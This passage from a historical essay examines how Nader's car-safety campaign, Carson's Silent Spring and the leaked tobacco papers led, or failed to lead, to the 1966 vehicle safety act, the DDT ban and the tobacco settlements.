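GM's surveillance of Nader fits Culpepper and colleagues' definition of a scandal better than his book does. Anyone could understand that a huge company had sent detectives after a man for criticising it, whereas readers had to follow an argument about axles, or about the two events in a crash, before they could be angry with GM over the Corvair.

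### Which revelation moved Congress?

The scandal over GM's detectives cannot explain why there was a bill, because President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his proposals on 2 March 1966, a week before GM's admission. He cited the familiar death toll and predicted that it would double to 100,000 a year by 1975. But the administration was in no hurry to impose standards, and Ribicoff asked whether the country would watch 50 million more cars leave the factories without any safety regulation.

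Congress then made the proposals stricter. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, the House passed a stronger version by 317 to 0 in August, and the negotiators who reconciled the two mostly kept the House's wording. Shortly before Johnson signed it, the trade paper *Automotive News* wrote that the law was "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago". The book, the detectives and most of the hearings all fell within those 15 months, so the remark does not show which mattered most.

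People closest to the bill thought the detectives' surveillance of Nader had strengthened it. Sonosky expected this as soon as he heard about the incident, and Nader later told the Academy of Achievement that the surveillance had outraged members of Congress and "helped the legislation". Both men had been involved in the fight over the bill, but the unanimous votes support their view. Opposing the bill had probably become risky, as in Culpepper and Lee's account of Dodd-Frank, since few politicians would have wanted to defend GM that summer.

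The book's own contribution is harder to judge, because Nader was also advising the subcommittee. Moynihan, Ribicoff and eventually the White House were all interested in car safety, so some federal law would probably have passed without the book, though perhaps a weaker and later one. The preparation view therefore explains well why there was a bill, but not how strong it was.

The death toll supports the casualties view less than it might seem to. Traffic accidents killed 1.5 million Americans between 1900 and 1964 without producing federal rules for car design, so deaths alone were not enough. But they did help, because GM could dispute what Nader wrote about the Corvair but not the number of deaths, and Ribicoff could open his first hearing by announcing that three more Americans would be dead within half an hour. Campaigners against a harm that nobody had counted would have no such figure.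 Nader got the country to see deaths it had learned to tolerate as a wrong that particular companies had committed. The case shows that an exposé can do this when people are already dying, but it is no evidence that one could have worked without the deaths.

### What the 1966 act required

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Johnson signed on 9 September 1966, required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles and banned the sale of any that did not meet them. Federal agents could enter factories and inspect safety records. Manufacturers had to tell the government and buyers about safety defects, and could be fined for violations. The early standards covered features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that would collapse instead of crushing the driver. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, dealt with state programmes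 such as licensing and accident investigation.

In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe how ambitious the vehicle law was. Congress expected the new agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, to make manufacturers develop equipment they would not have developed on their own, and to treat cost as secondary to safety. It wanted every car to protect its occupants, regardless of what they could afford. The agency's power to oversee recalls of defective cars was almost an afterthought.

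### Was Nader right about the Corvair?

That September Nader asked the government to investigate the Corvair. The resulting report, NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972), compared a 1963 Corvair with a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a later Corvair. It concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than some other cars of its time.

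The engineers accepted that the Corvair's handling changed in a hard turn. At a sideways acceleration of 0.4 to 0.5 g (40 to 50 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), the car began to turn more sharply than the driver was steering. Drivers could not control it beyond 0.6 g. But NHTSA cited GM research in which drivers surprised by an obstacle did not attempt turns above about 0.3 g. Three independent engineers reviewed the investigation and agreed that the car had no safety defect.

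Ate Up With Motor objects that NHTSA tested every car with its maximum load. Weight in the back of a Corvair lowered the inner ends of the axle and changed the angle of the wheels, which probably fixed the fault Titus had described. Titus had corrected it by putting about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver. One of Nader's associates had asked NHTSA to also test the cars with a full load, and the engineers apparently overlooked the "also". The explanation is persuasive, especially since other experienced drivers had complained about the car, but it is based on the geometry of the suspension rather than a new test. It also does not show whether a lightly loaded Corvair was worse than a lightly loaded Volkswagen.

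Roosevelt sent two men to check Sinclair's charges before Congress voted on meat inspection, but the government did not test Nader's best-known charge, that the Corvair's suspension made it unsafe, until years after the car safety law had passed. The case for the law did not depend on that charge, because collapsible steering columns protect drivers even in cars with sound suspensions.

### Did the law save lives?

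In 1975 the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman objected more generally that people drive more recklessly when they feel safer. If new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 per cent but drivers then have 25 per cent more crashes, just as many drivers will die as before, and they will hit more pedestrians. Peltzman's assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the new equipment and compared it with the actual rate. Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016) that the assistant "couldn't find any benefit". Peltzman concluded that the rules had protected people inside cars but that more deaths among people outside them had cancelled the gain.

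Other researchers challenged Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies that had found substantial reductions in deaths among people in cars. The *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions, yet he had to predict how many deaths would have occurred without the rules. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of the riskier driving that Peltzman described, but the protection from the equipment far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no such effect. Drivers may take more risks in safer cars, but these later results make it unlikely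 that the added risk cancelled the benefits of the rules.

Road deaths kept rising after 1966, to a peak of 55,600 in 1973, but Americans were also driving more. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 4.1 in 1973 and 1.1 in 2019.

Estimates of the lives saved depend on how much of this fall one attributes to safer cars. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, credited the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. The Nation gives an example of the kind of calculation that produces such totals. At the 1966 death rate, 167,956 people would have died in 2014, instead of 32,675. This calculation credits safer cars with the effects of every other improvement as well. According to Safety+Health's *NHTSA*, the agency also attributes the long decline to better roads, measures against drunk driving, and faster and better medical care.

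Counting only vehicle technology, NHTSA estimates that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, 329,715 of them by seat belts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Even this figure overstates the effect of the 1966 act, because it starts six years before the law and NHTSA (2015) included improvements that no rule required. Some of the lives saved also depended on state laws that made people wear seat belts.

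### From standards to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA had largely stopped writing new standards by the mid-1980s and turned to recalls, a power Congress had hardly considered. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and the agency lost six of the ten such cases in its first decade. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to supply for equipment that few cars yet had. Courts were much more lenient with the agency on recalls. If it could show more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, it did not have to prove that anyone had been hurt.

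Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. A week after clearing the Corvair's handling, NHTSA (1972) announced a record year of recalls, including more than 770,000 Corvairs whose heaters might let in exhaust fumes. But a later federal survey attributed only 2.4 per cent of crashes to vehicle failure. Design standards, unlike repairs to bad parts, can protect people in the far more common crashes that drivers cause. This had been Nader's main argument for regulating design.

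Recalls have a political advantage because they identify a faulty product and a company to blame, as a scandal does, whereas standards can inconvenience everyone. When many 1974 models would not start until people fastened their seat belts, many motorists complained to Congress. Safety advocates estimated that the device could save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the agency from requiring it, and banned warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The same legislation strengthened the agency's recall powers.

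The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that a close look at the data did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst agree that the agency began writing more rules again around 2000, but they found that most of these required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install.

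## Can an uncertain harm be exposed? Silent Spring and DDT

Nader could start from about 49,000 road deaths a year, a figure that not even General Motors disputed. The biologist Rachel Carson had no such figure when she published *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about synthetic pesticides. She could show that these chemicals had killed birds and fish, but she could not prove her fear that small amounts, absorbed over many years, were giving people cancer. She wrote that people naturally shrug off a vague threat of future disaster. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all US use of DDT, the best known of these pesticides. Even then, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), opponents of DDT admitted that there might be little evidence of direct harm to people.

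### What Carson could prove

Farmers took up DDT after the Second World War because it was cheap and kept killing insects long after they had sprayed it. Because it lasted, it also spread, and by 1963 scientists had found it in most major American rivers, in the oil of fish that live far out at sea, and in the fat of Americans who had never worked with it, at an average of 12 parts per million. These findings appear in *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. President John F. Kennedy requested it after *The New Yorker* printed excerpts from Carson's *Silent Spring*, and it covers much of the same evidence as the book.

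Animals store DDT in their fat, so a predator takes in what all its prey have stored. One of Carson's best-known examples was Clear Lake in California, where officials treated the water with DDD, a close relative of DDT, in 1949, 1954 and 1957 to get rid of a gnat that annoyed visitors. According to EBSCO, more than a hundred diving birds called grebes died in the winter after the second treatment. The water contained 0.02 parts per million of the chemical, but the plankton contained 5 parts per million, 250 times as much. The fat of the fish that the grebes ate contained hundreds or thousands of parts per million.

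Robins died in much the same way. Towns in Wisconsin and Michigan sprayed their elms to stop a tree disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and survived, and robins then ate the worms. The committee reported that bird mortality approached 80 per cent in the most heavily sprayed areas. Some of the deaths followed programmes that officials had carried out exactly as planned, so the committee did not blame careless users for all of them.

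The evidence on people was much weaker. A few volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for months had no apparent ill effects. Rats that ate it at 5 parts per million developed changes in the liver but no tumours. Dieldrin and aldrin, which belong to the same family as DDT but are more poisonous, quadrupled the frequency of liver tumours in mice. Pesticides of all kinds killed about 150 Americans a year, around half of them children who had come across the chemicals at home, but these accidental deaths did not show whether traces in food were dangerous. The committee thought the studies too limited to predict the long-term effects even of DDT, which scientists had studied more than any other pesticide.

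Carson also made some disputable claims about birds. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Roundtable Discussion of Silent Spring by Rachel Carson*, the industry chemist Thomas Jukes objected to her statement that few eggs hatched when quail ate DDT, because the original study had reported that 67 per cent hatched. *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007) describes a more systematic check from 1964, in which a reviewer named Davis looked up 23 of her most striking examples and figures. He judged the facts "essentially correct", although he thought she had selected them heavily and sometimes stretched their meaning.

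### A town that did not exist

The book opens with a two-page fable about a prosperous town "in the heart of America". A white powder falls on it, hens' eggs stop hatching, children fall ill at play and die within hours, and in spring no birds sing. Carson then says that the town does not exist, but that each of its misfortunes has happened somewhere. Krupke and colleagues report that she wrote the fable to draw in readers who would have been put off by the science in the next chapter. Most literary critics admired it, but many scientists were appalled, and the dying children did go far beyond what anyone knew about residues in food.

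Later chapters name real places, such as Clear Lake, East Lansing in Michigan, and Hinsdale in Illinois, where a resident had written to an ornithologist about the disappearance of the town's birds. Readers could notice whether there were robins on the lawn, even though they could not see the DDT in their fat. In 1964 the zoologist Robert Rudd published a book for scientists with the same conclusions as Carson's. Her critics mostly ignored it, much as the public had ignored Adolphe Smith's articles in *The Lancet* on slaughterhouses.

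*Rhetoric and Response* (Mart 2010) shows that little in *Silent Spring* was new and that earlier events had prepared readers for it. Scientists had been warning about DDT since 1945, when *Reader's Digest* turned down Carson's proposal for an article on it. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas from the air against fire ants and gypsy moths. Fish and birds died, farmers and conservationists protested, and residents of Long Island went to court. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found that growers had sprayed cranberry bogs with a weedkiller that could cause cancer, and that some of the fruit had reached the market. Frightened shoppers boycotted cranberries. *Reader's Digest* published a critical article on pesticides the same year.

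The cranberry scare probably helped Carson most on cancer, where her evidence was weakest, because Americans had already learned from it to connect farm chemicals with the disease. But the scare was about a residue, and nobody had to fall ill for it to happen, so it doesn't show that her book depended on a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, is harder to discount. It became front-page news in the United States in July 1962, between the magazine excerpts in June and the book in September. By the middle of August, Carson had received more than 400 admiring letters, and four members of Congress had read parts of the excerpts into the record. Some of that reaction must have come after the thalidomide news, but it is impossible to say how much the news caused.

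### The industry's reply

Velsicol, the only maker of the pesticides chlordane and heptachlor, tried to stop the publication of Silent Spring. Its lawyer sent the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, a five-page letter that listed alleged errors and threatened a libel suit. The letter also hinted that Carson was part of a plot to reduce Western food supplies to "East-curtain parity", the level of the communist countries. Houghton Mifflin published the book anyway. Velsicol also warned the National Audubon Society, which planned to print excerpts, that its staff "had wives and children to feed".

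In October 1962 Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", which parodied Carson's fable by describing a country that suffers famine and disease without pesticides. It was a clever answer because it set one imagined future against another and left readers to decide which was more likely. The manufacturers' trade association hired a public relations firm and warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. Krupke and colleagues put the cost of the campaign at more than $250,000, while the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* gives $25,000.

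Other critics attacked Carson herself. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* quotes a letter from Ezra Taft Benson, a former secretary of agriculture, who called her "probably a communist" and wondered why a "spinster was so worried about genetics". Reviewers described her as hysterical. They could also dismiss her as an amateur because she had no post at a university or laboratory, although she had a master's degree in zoology and had worked at the US Fish and Wildlife Service for sixteen years.

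It is hard to tell how well the campaign worked. Krupke and colleagues list hostile reviews in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and many newspapers, but Mart found most press stories overwhelmingly positive. The Entomological Society of America surveyed the public in 1962 and 1963 and reported no statistical change in opinion about the need to control insects or the use of insecticides. The society had an interest in that answer, and Carson did not want to abolish all pesticides. Still, the surveys give some reason to doubt that the bestseller had changed most people's minds.

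### Television and the president's scientists

On 3 April 1963 CBS broadcast an hour-long programme about the book. Carson had cancer and was weak from the treatment, but she seemed calm and reasonable, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Silent Spring on Television*. Her main opponent was Robert White-Stevens, an industry spokesman in a white laboratory coat, who predicted that if people followed her teachings "we would return to the Dark Ages". Viewers had heard for months that Carson was a hysterical woman, and they could now judge whether she or White-Stevens was exaggerating.

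The next day, Abraham Ribicoff, the senator who later held the hearings on car safety, announced hearings on pollution and pesticides. They opened on 16 May, the day after Kennedy released his scientists' report.

The President's Science Advisory Committee praised pesticides for increasing harvests and controlling disease, and said that farmers must go on using them. But it accepted Carson's evidence on persistence, food chains and wildlife, and wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal". It also wrote that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring* appeared. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, Carson and the press treated the committee's report as a vindication, and it did much to silence her critics.

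Neill and Reynolds had made a similar check of Sinclair's claims in 1906, but they could walk through a building and describe what they saw. Kennedy's scientists could not observe a cancer that might appear in twenty years. They could confirm that Carson's question was serious and that nobody had answered it, and this mattered more than an answer would have, because Congress changed the law the next year.

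### From a bestseller to a ban

Before 1964 the Department of Agriculture could refuse to register a pesticide, but the maker could then demand registration "under protest" and go on selling it. Nothing on the label showed that the government had objected. The department could only report the maker to a federal prosecutor, who might not take the case. Kennedy's scientists recommended ending the practice. The department already disliked it, and the secretary of agriculture told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he strongly supported the change. In May 1964 Congress abolished registration under protest with *Public Law 88-305* (1964) and gave the department a procedure for cancelling registrations.

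From 1967, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a new group of scientists and lawyers, joined older conservation societies in challenging DDT in court. In Wisconsin, opponents asked the state to rule on whether DDT polluted the water. The hearing began in December 1968, and EDF's lawyer could cross-examine the chemical's defenders, which no reader of *Silent Spring* had been able to do. Wisconsin and seven other states eventually outlawed DDT except in emergencies.

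In October 1969 EDF and other groups petitioned the secretary of agriculture to cancel every federal registration of DDT. He began cancelling some uses and said he was still studying the others. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had intended "any substantial question of safety" to start the cancellation procedure, in which the manufacturer would have to prove that its product was safe. The secretary had conceded that such a question existed. He had found that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals and that nobody knew what small doses did to people. The court therefore ordered the government to issue cancellation notices for all the remaining uses.

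Through this ruling, public attention to DDT led to a rule. Officials had put off a decision for years because of the uncertainty about DDT, and the court held that this same uncertainty required them to begin proceedings. If a similar law had covered the valve at the invented chemical plant, the engineers' six years of warnings would have been enough to start proceedings, and the company would have had to show that the valve was safe. EDF's lawyers won the ruling, but they relied on an amendment that Congress had passed during the excitement over Carson's book.

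The ruling forced a decision on DDT but left the outcome open. By then the newly created EPA had taken over pesticides from the Department of Agriculture. William Ruckelshaus, its first administrator, issued the notices but refused to suspend sales in the meantime because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard. At the request of 31 companies that made DDT products, EPA held a seven-month hearing that produced 9,312 pages of testimony from 125 expert witnesses. In April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, found in DDT's favour and recommended keeping nearly all the uses still in dispute.

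Ruckelshaus reviewed the case himself and overruled Sweeney. On 14 June 1972 he announced the end of almost all remaining uses of DDT on crops, effective 31 December. He relied on DDT's persistence, its build-up in food chains and its possible dangers to people, and argued that farmers had adequate substitutes. The substitutes could be more poisonous in the short run, so he allowed six months to teach farmers to handle them. In effect he accepted a greater risk of poisonings that doctors could recognise to reduce a long-term risk that nobody could measure.

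Defenders of DDT have long complained about the reversal. timpanogos.blog's *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020) quotes the commentator Steven Milloy's charge that Ruckelshaus "ignored the decision of his own administrative law judge". The D.C. Circuit had already addressed this objection in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The judges found that Ruckelshaus had given Sweeney's report enough weight, and noted that Sweeney specialized in coal mine accidents and had no particular expertise on the subject. They held that the evidence was enough to uphold the ban, even if it did not prove "beyond a reasonable doubt" that DDT was hazardous, but added that the same evidence might have supported the opposite decision.

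Since the evidence could support either decision, it mattered who made it. A secretary of agriculture, whose department also served the farmers who sprayed DDT, might well have accepted Sweeney's recommendation. The Environment & Society Portal credits the creation of EPA in 1970 partly to pressure on politicians after the first Earth Day, at a time when events such as an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara and a fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland had kept the environment in the headlines. Exposure was therefore not the only cause of the ban, since visible damage of other kinds helped create the agency that imposed it.

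The ban was also easier to impose than it would have been in 1962. American use of DDT had peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before the book, and fallen by about 85 per cent by the early 1970s. EPA attributes the fall to resistant insects and better alternatives as well as to public concern and government restrictions. Only one company still made the basic chemical, and more than 80 per cent of the DDT still used went on cotton.

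Congress passed a much broader pesticide law that October, requiring EPA to refuse any product with unreasonable adverse effects on the environment. Even so, total farm use of pesticides doubled between 1962 and 1994. Mart thinks Carson's moderation contributed to this. To avoid looking like a crank, she repeatedly said that she objected only to the misuse of pesticides, and sympathetic newspapers repeated this reassurance. The industry could then accept the criticism, give up its most notorious product and go on selling others.

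### The charge that the ban cost lives

Jukes, who had disputed Carson's figures on quail, argued in 1971 that a ban would turn the world against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and cost lives. Later accusations went further. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* claims that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. By 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, claims that her book had indirectly killed millions of Africans were widespread online.

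Ruckelshaus's order still allowed DDT to be used against malaria. The order, which timpanogos.blog (2014) reprints from the *Federal Register*, ended DDT's use on crops such as cotton, peanuts and cabbage, but expressly lifted the cancellation for public health officials' disease control programmes. It had no force in other countries, and American companies could still export DDT to them. The Environment & Society Portal adds that by the early 1970s mosquitoes were becoming resistant because farmers had used so much DDT, and that the World Health Organization reluctantly stopped using it against malaria, but not because of *Silent Spring*.

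The order's wording only partly answers Jukes, because he predicted prejudice, and a foreign health ministry or aid agency could turn against DDT without a law requiring it to. American DDT exports fell by half, from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, but the ban cannot have directly caused that fall because it took effect only on the last day of 1972.

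## Do leaked documents lead to laws or to lawsuits? The tobacco papers

Carson could not prove that DDT was killing people, but scientists had much stronger evidence against cigarettes. Laboratory studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and in January 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's leading health authority, confirmed the link in a widely publicised report. By 1988 the Surgeon General had concluded that nicotine was addictive in much the same way as heroin. In the 1990s smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, about eight times the number who died on the roads in 1965.

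Congress nevertheless did little. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) lists six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, which mainly required warnings, banned broadcast advertising and pressed the states to outlaw sales to minors. Some of these suited the industry. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered manufacturers to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", but Congress had the order delayed and then required a label saying only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies supported the ban on broadcast advertising because, according to Rabin (2008) in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, stations had had to run antismoking messages since 1967 to balance the advertisements, and the companies feared those messages more than they valued their own advertisements.

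Smokers did no better in court, where they brought more than 200 claims from the mid-1950s to the early 1990s and lost every one. The companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer and that smokers had chosen to take the risk. Each new official warning weakened the first argument but strengthened the second. After the 1964 report, a public relations firm privately advised the industry to mail a copy to every citizen so that adults would have to accept responsibility for smoking, but the executives vehemently refused (Kersh and Morone, 2005, *Obesity, Courts, and the New Politics of Public Health*).

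### The papers from Louisville

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks newspapers were printing a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, then general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

The memo came from Merrell Williams, a former drama teacher who earned $9 an hour sorting Brown & Williamson's papers at the company's law firm in Louisville, Kentucky. Over four years he smuggled out thousands of pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72* (2013) reports that he failed to interest an investigative reporter, an antismoking group and a federal prosecutor. A lawyer then asked the company for $2.5 million on his behalf, and the company got a court order that stopped Williams from discussing the papers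 even with his own lawyer.

Williams eventually found Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had made a fortune from asbestos cases. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had questioned the executives. The two men were already preparing Moore's lawsuit against the industry. Scruggs also bought Williams a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, so Brown & Williamson's lawyers could question him about the gifts and payments as well as about nicotine.

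On 12 May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studied tobacco, received a box of 4,000 pages. The sender gave his name as "Mr. Butts", a cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Glantz's office was tiny, so he put the box in the university library. *The cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996) shows how much this helped. In 1995 Brown & Williamson demanded the papers back, which confirmed that they were genuine, and then sued. But the librarians were already planning to publish the papers on a disc and on the web, so the company had to ask judges to forbid publication, which American courts rarely do. The California Supreme Court refused on 29 June, and the library started posting the papers within a day.

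Three weeks later the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) devoted five articles to them. The Lancet's *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995) called the findings "hardly new", because the national press had reported most of them a year earlier. That was fair, but lawyers and researchers could now examine the papers themselves instead of relying on news stories.

Brown & Williamson had more success against a witness, its former executive Jeffrey Wigand. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's leaders regarded cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine". CBS shelved the interview in November 1995 for fear of a lawsuit and broadcast parts of it only in January 1996, according to *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997). Weiner notes that the company had not needed to threaten the network. The company could also try to discredit Wigand, but it could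 hardly call the leaked papers forgeries after claiming them as its property.

### Why the papers were worth more in court

The papers showed what the tobacco companies had known about smoking, and when, while they were telling the public something else. The documents added little to what doctors knew. Proof that a company lied may decide whether a court makes it pay, but legislators can regulate a dangerous product without such proof.

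The papers undermined the defence that smokers had chosen the risk. The industry's lawyers had seen this danger. An internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, passed on a law firm's reminder about addiction: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". Smokers also had not made an informed choice if the companies had misled them about smoking.

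Proof of deceit also let lawyers sue for fraud, which juries can punish with damages far above the plaintiff's losses. In one California case, a smoker's lawyer assembled 790 company documents. The judge admitted only ten, but the jury still awarded $50 million in punitive damages, more than twice what the smoker had asked for.

Moore filed his suit in May 1994 on behalf of the state rather than individual smokers, so the companies couldn't argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Mississippi had paid to treat poor people with smoking-related diseases, and Moore argued that the companies had unjustly profited at the taxpayers' expense. Rabin thinks this theory was shaky, because the profits were unjust only if the companies rather than the smokers were responsible for the harm, and earlier juries had decided that question in the companies' favour.

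In April 1994 Florida's legislature removed the difficulty by abolishing the defence that smokers had assumed the risk, though only for suits in which the state sought its medical costs, and by letting the state prove its losses with statistics. The law does not look like a product of public outcry. Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers drafted it and that it passed without debate, attached to an obscure bill in the last week of the session.

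A lawsuit also requires fewer people to agree than a statute does. Congress had long avoided the subject because the states differed so much. Kentucky and North Carolina defended tobacco growers, while Utah and California wanted strict limits. Moore could sue without anyone's vote, and private lawyers financed his case for a share of any winnings. When Mississippi's governor sued to stop him, the state's supreme court rejected the petition.

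Moore did not need public support. Before filing, Scruggs commissioned a poll in four Mississippi counties, which suggested that a jury would probably find against the state. He had the pollster remove everyone who disliked lawsuits in general, and the result was the same. He and Moore therefore chose a court where a judge, not a jury, would decide the case. The poll may have been taken too early to reflect the scandal over the papers, so it does not show that the public was indifferent. But Moore and Scruggs designed the suit to work without the anger on which Culpepper and Lee's theory depends.

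### Thirty-five million pages

Courts can also force a company to disclose more papers. Before a trial, each side must hand over documents that bear on the case, and a leak helps lawyers know what to ask for. Walburn (1999), one of the lawyers who sued for the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross, describes how this worked there in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Williams had taken about 4,000 pages, and many lawyers elsewhere thought they were enough. The Minnesota team suspected that the companies had withheld the best ones, and it obtained about 35 million pages in four years.

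The companies resisted almost every request. Their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". It took sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the lawyers' indexes of company files, and the companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court.

The companies also claimed that many papers were confidential communications between lawyer and client, but some were scientific reports that they had given to lawyers to keep. American courts do not protect such reports, or communications that further a crime or fraud, and they released about 40,000 more documents on these grounds towards the end of the trial. One, from 1955, summarised studies that linked smoking to lung cancer.

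The lawyers could then use the companies' files to challenge their testimony. Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified in 1998 that he did not know whether anybody had died from smoking. Three British scientists who visited the American companies in 1958 had reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

The companies settled on 8 May 1998, agreeing to pay about $6.5 billion, end billboard advertising in Minnesota and keep the documents open to the public. Walburn gives the documents much of the credit for the settlement. The companies blamed the judge and the state's tough consumer laws, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008).

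### The deal that Congress would not pass

By then some 40 states had sued. Mississippi had settled for $3.6 billion in July 1997 and Florida for $11.3 billion a month later. Together with the Texas and Minnesota settlements, these came to about $40 billion over 25 years.

In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general had also agreed on a national settlement, which included FDA regulation of cigarettes and some protection for the companies from further lawsuits. Only Congress could enact it. Senator John McCain, who managed the bill, made it stricter to satisfy health campaigners. The companies then withdrew their support and paid for an advertising campaign against it. The bill failed in 1998, four years into the scandal, even though the companies had accepted an earlier version.

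The lawyers went back to negotiating in private. On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies and the remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies promised to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. They gave up billboards and advertisements on public transport, limited their sponsorship of events, closed the Tobacco Institute and paid for a new antismoking foundation. In return the states dropped their claims. The agreement included neither FDA regulation nor the penalties that the 1997 deal would have imposed if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule.

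Derthick attributes the states' unanimity mostly to money. The first four settlements had raised cigarette prices everywhere, so smokers in the other states were already helping to pay Mississippi and Florida. Six states that had never sued signed anyway. Many of the others had weak cases. An Indiana judge had thrown out that state's suit because its losses were too remote from the harm to smokers, and the companies' memos could not overcome that objection.

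Critics thought the agreement served the people who made it. It protected the big companies from new competitors, earned private lawyers billions in fees and, as the Cato Institute complained, passed the cost on to smokers. But the resulting price increase was also the agreement's main benefit to health. Rabin cites an estimate that the agreement added 39 cents to the price of a pack, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by 7.9 per cent between 1998 and 1999. The states could spend the settlement money as they liked, and they spent much of it on projects unrelated to tobacco.

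### Why the FDA lost

The papers had also encouraged the FDA to act without waiting for Congress. Under the 1938 drug law, the agency could regulate products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Cigarette makers did not advertise nicotine's effects, so the FDA had always said that ordinary cigarettes were outside its authority. Company files now gave it evidence of what the makers intended. The Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* cited memos from the early 1970s in which R.J. Reynolds scientists called the cigarette "a vehicle for delivery of nicotine".

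In August 1996 the FDA banned sales to anyone under 18, most vending machines, and billboards near schools and playgrounds. It also limited most print advertisements to black text on white. The companies sued, and for their first motion they accepted the FDA's findings about nicotine and about the companies' intentions. The Supreme Court still ruled in their favor, five to four, in March 2000.

The majority reasoned that the drug law lets the FDA keep a product on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had documented at length that cigarettes were unsafe, so it would have to ban them if it had authority over them. But Congress's six tobacco laws all assumed that cigarettes would remain on sale, so the majority concluded that Congress had never meant the FDA to have that authority.

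The FDA's evidence of danger therefore counted against it, and the proof of intent made no difference. The lawyers who fought DDT had a more favorable law, because Congress had amended it after *Silent Spring*. The FDA had to rely on a 1938 law, and a series of later laws weakened its case.

### A verdict of racketeering

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, seeking $280 billion in past profits. An appeals court ruled out that remedy in 2005. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that most of the companies had broken the law by deceiving the public for decades. She banned labels such as "light" and "low tar". She also ordered the companies to keep releasing documents from smoking lawsuits for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*.

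The government had also wanted billions of dollars for programmes to help smokers quit, but Kessler said she lacked the authority to order them, CSP Daily News' *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit* reported. Tobacco shares then hit new highs, according to FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*. Kessler did order the companies to publish statements correcting their past claims. After years of appeals, the first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017.

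### What the lawsuits changed

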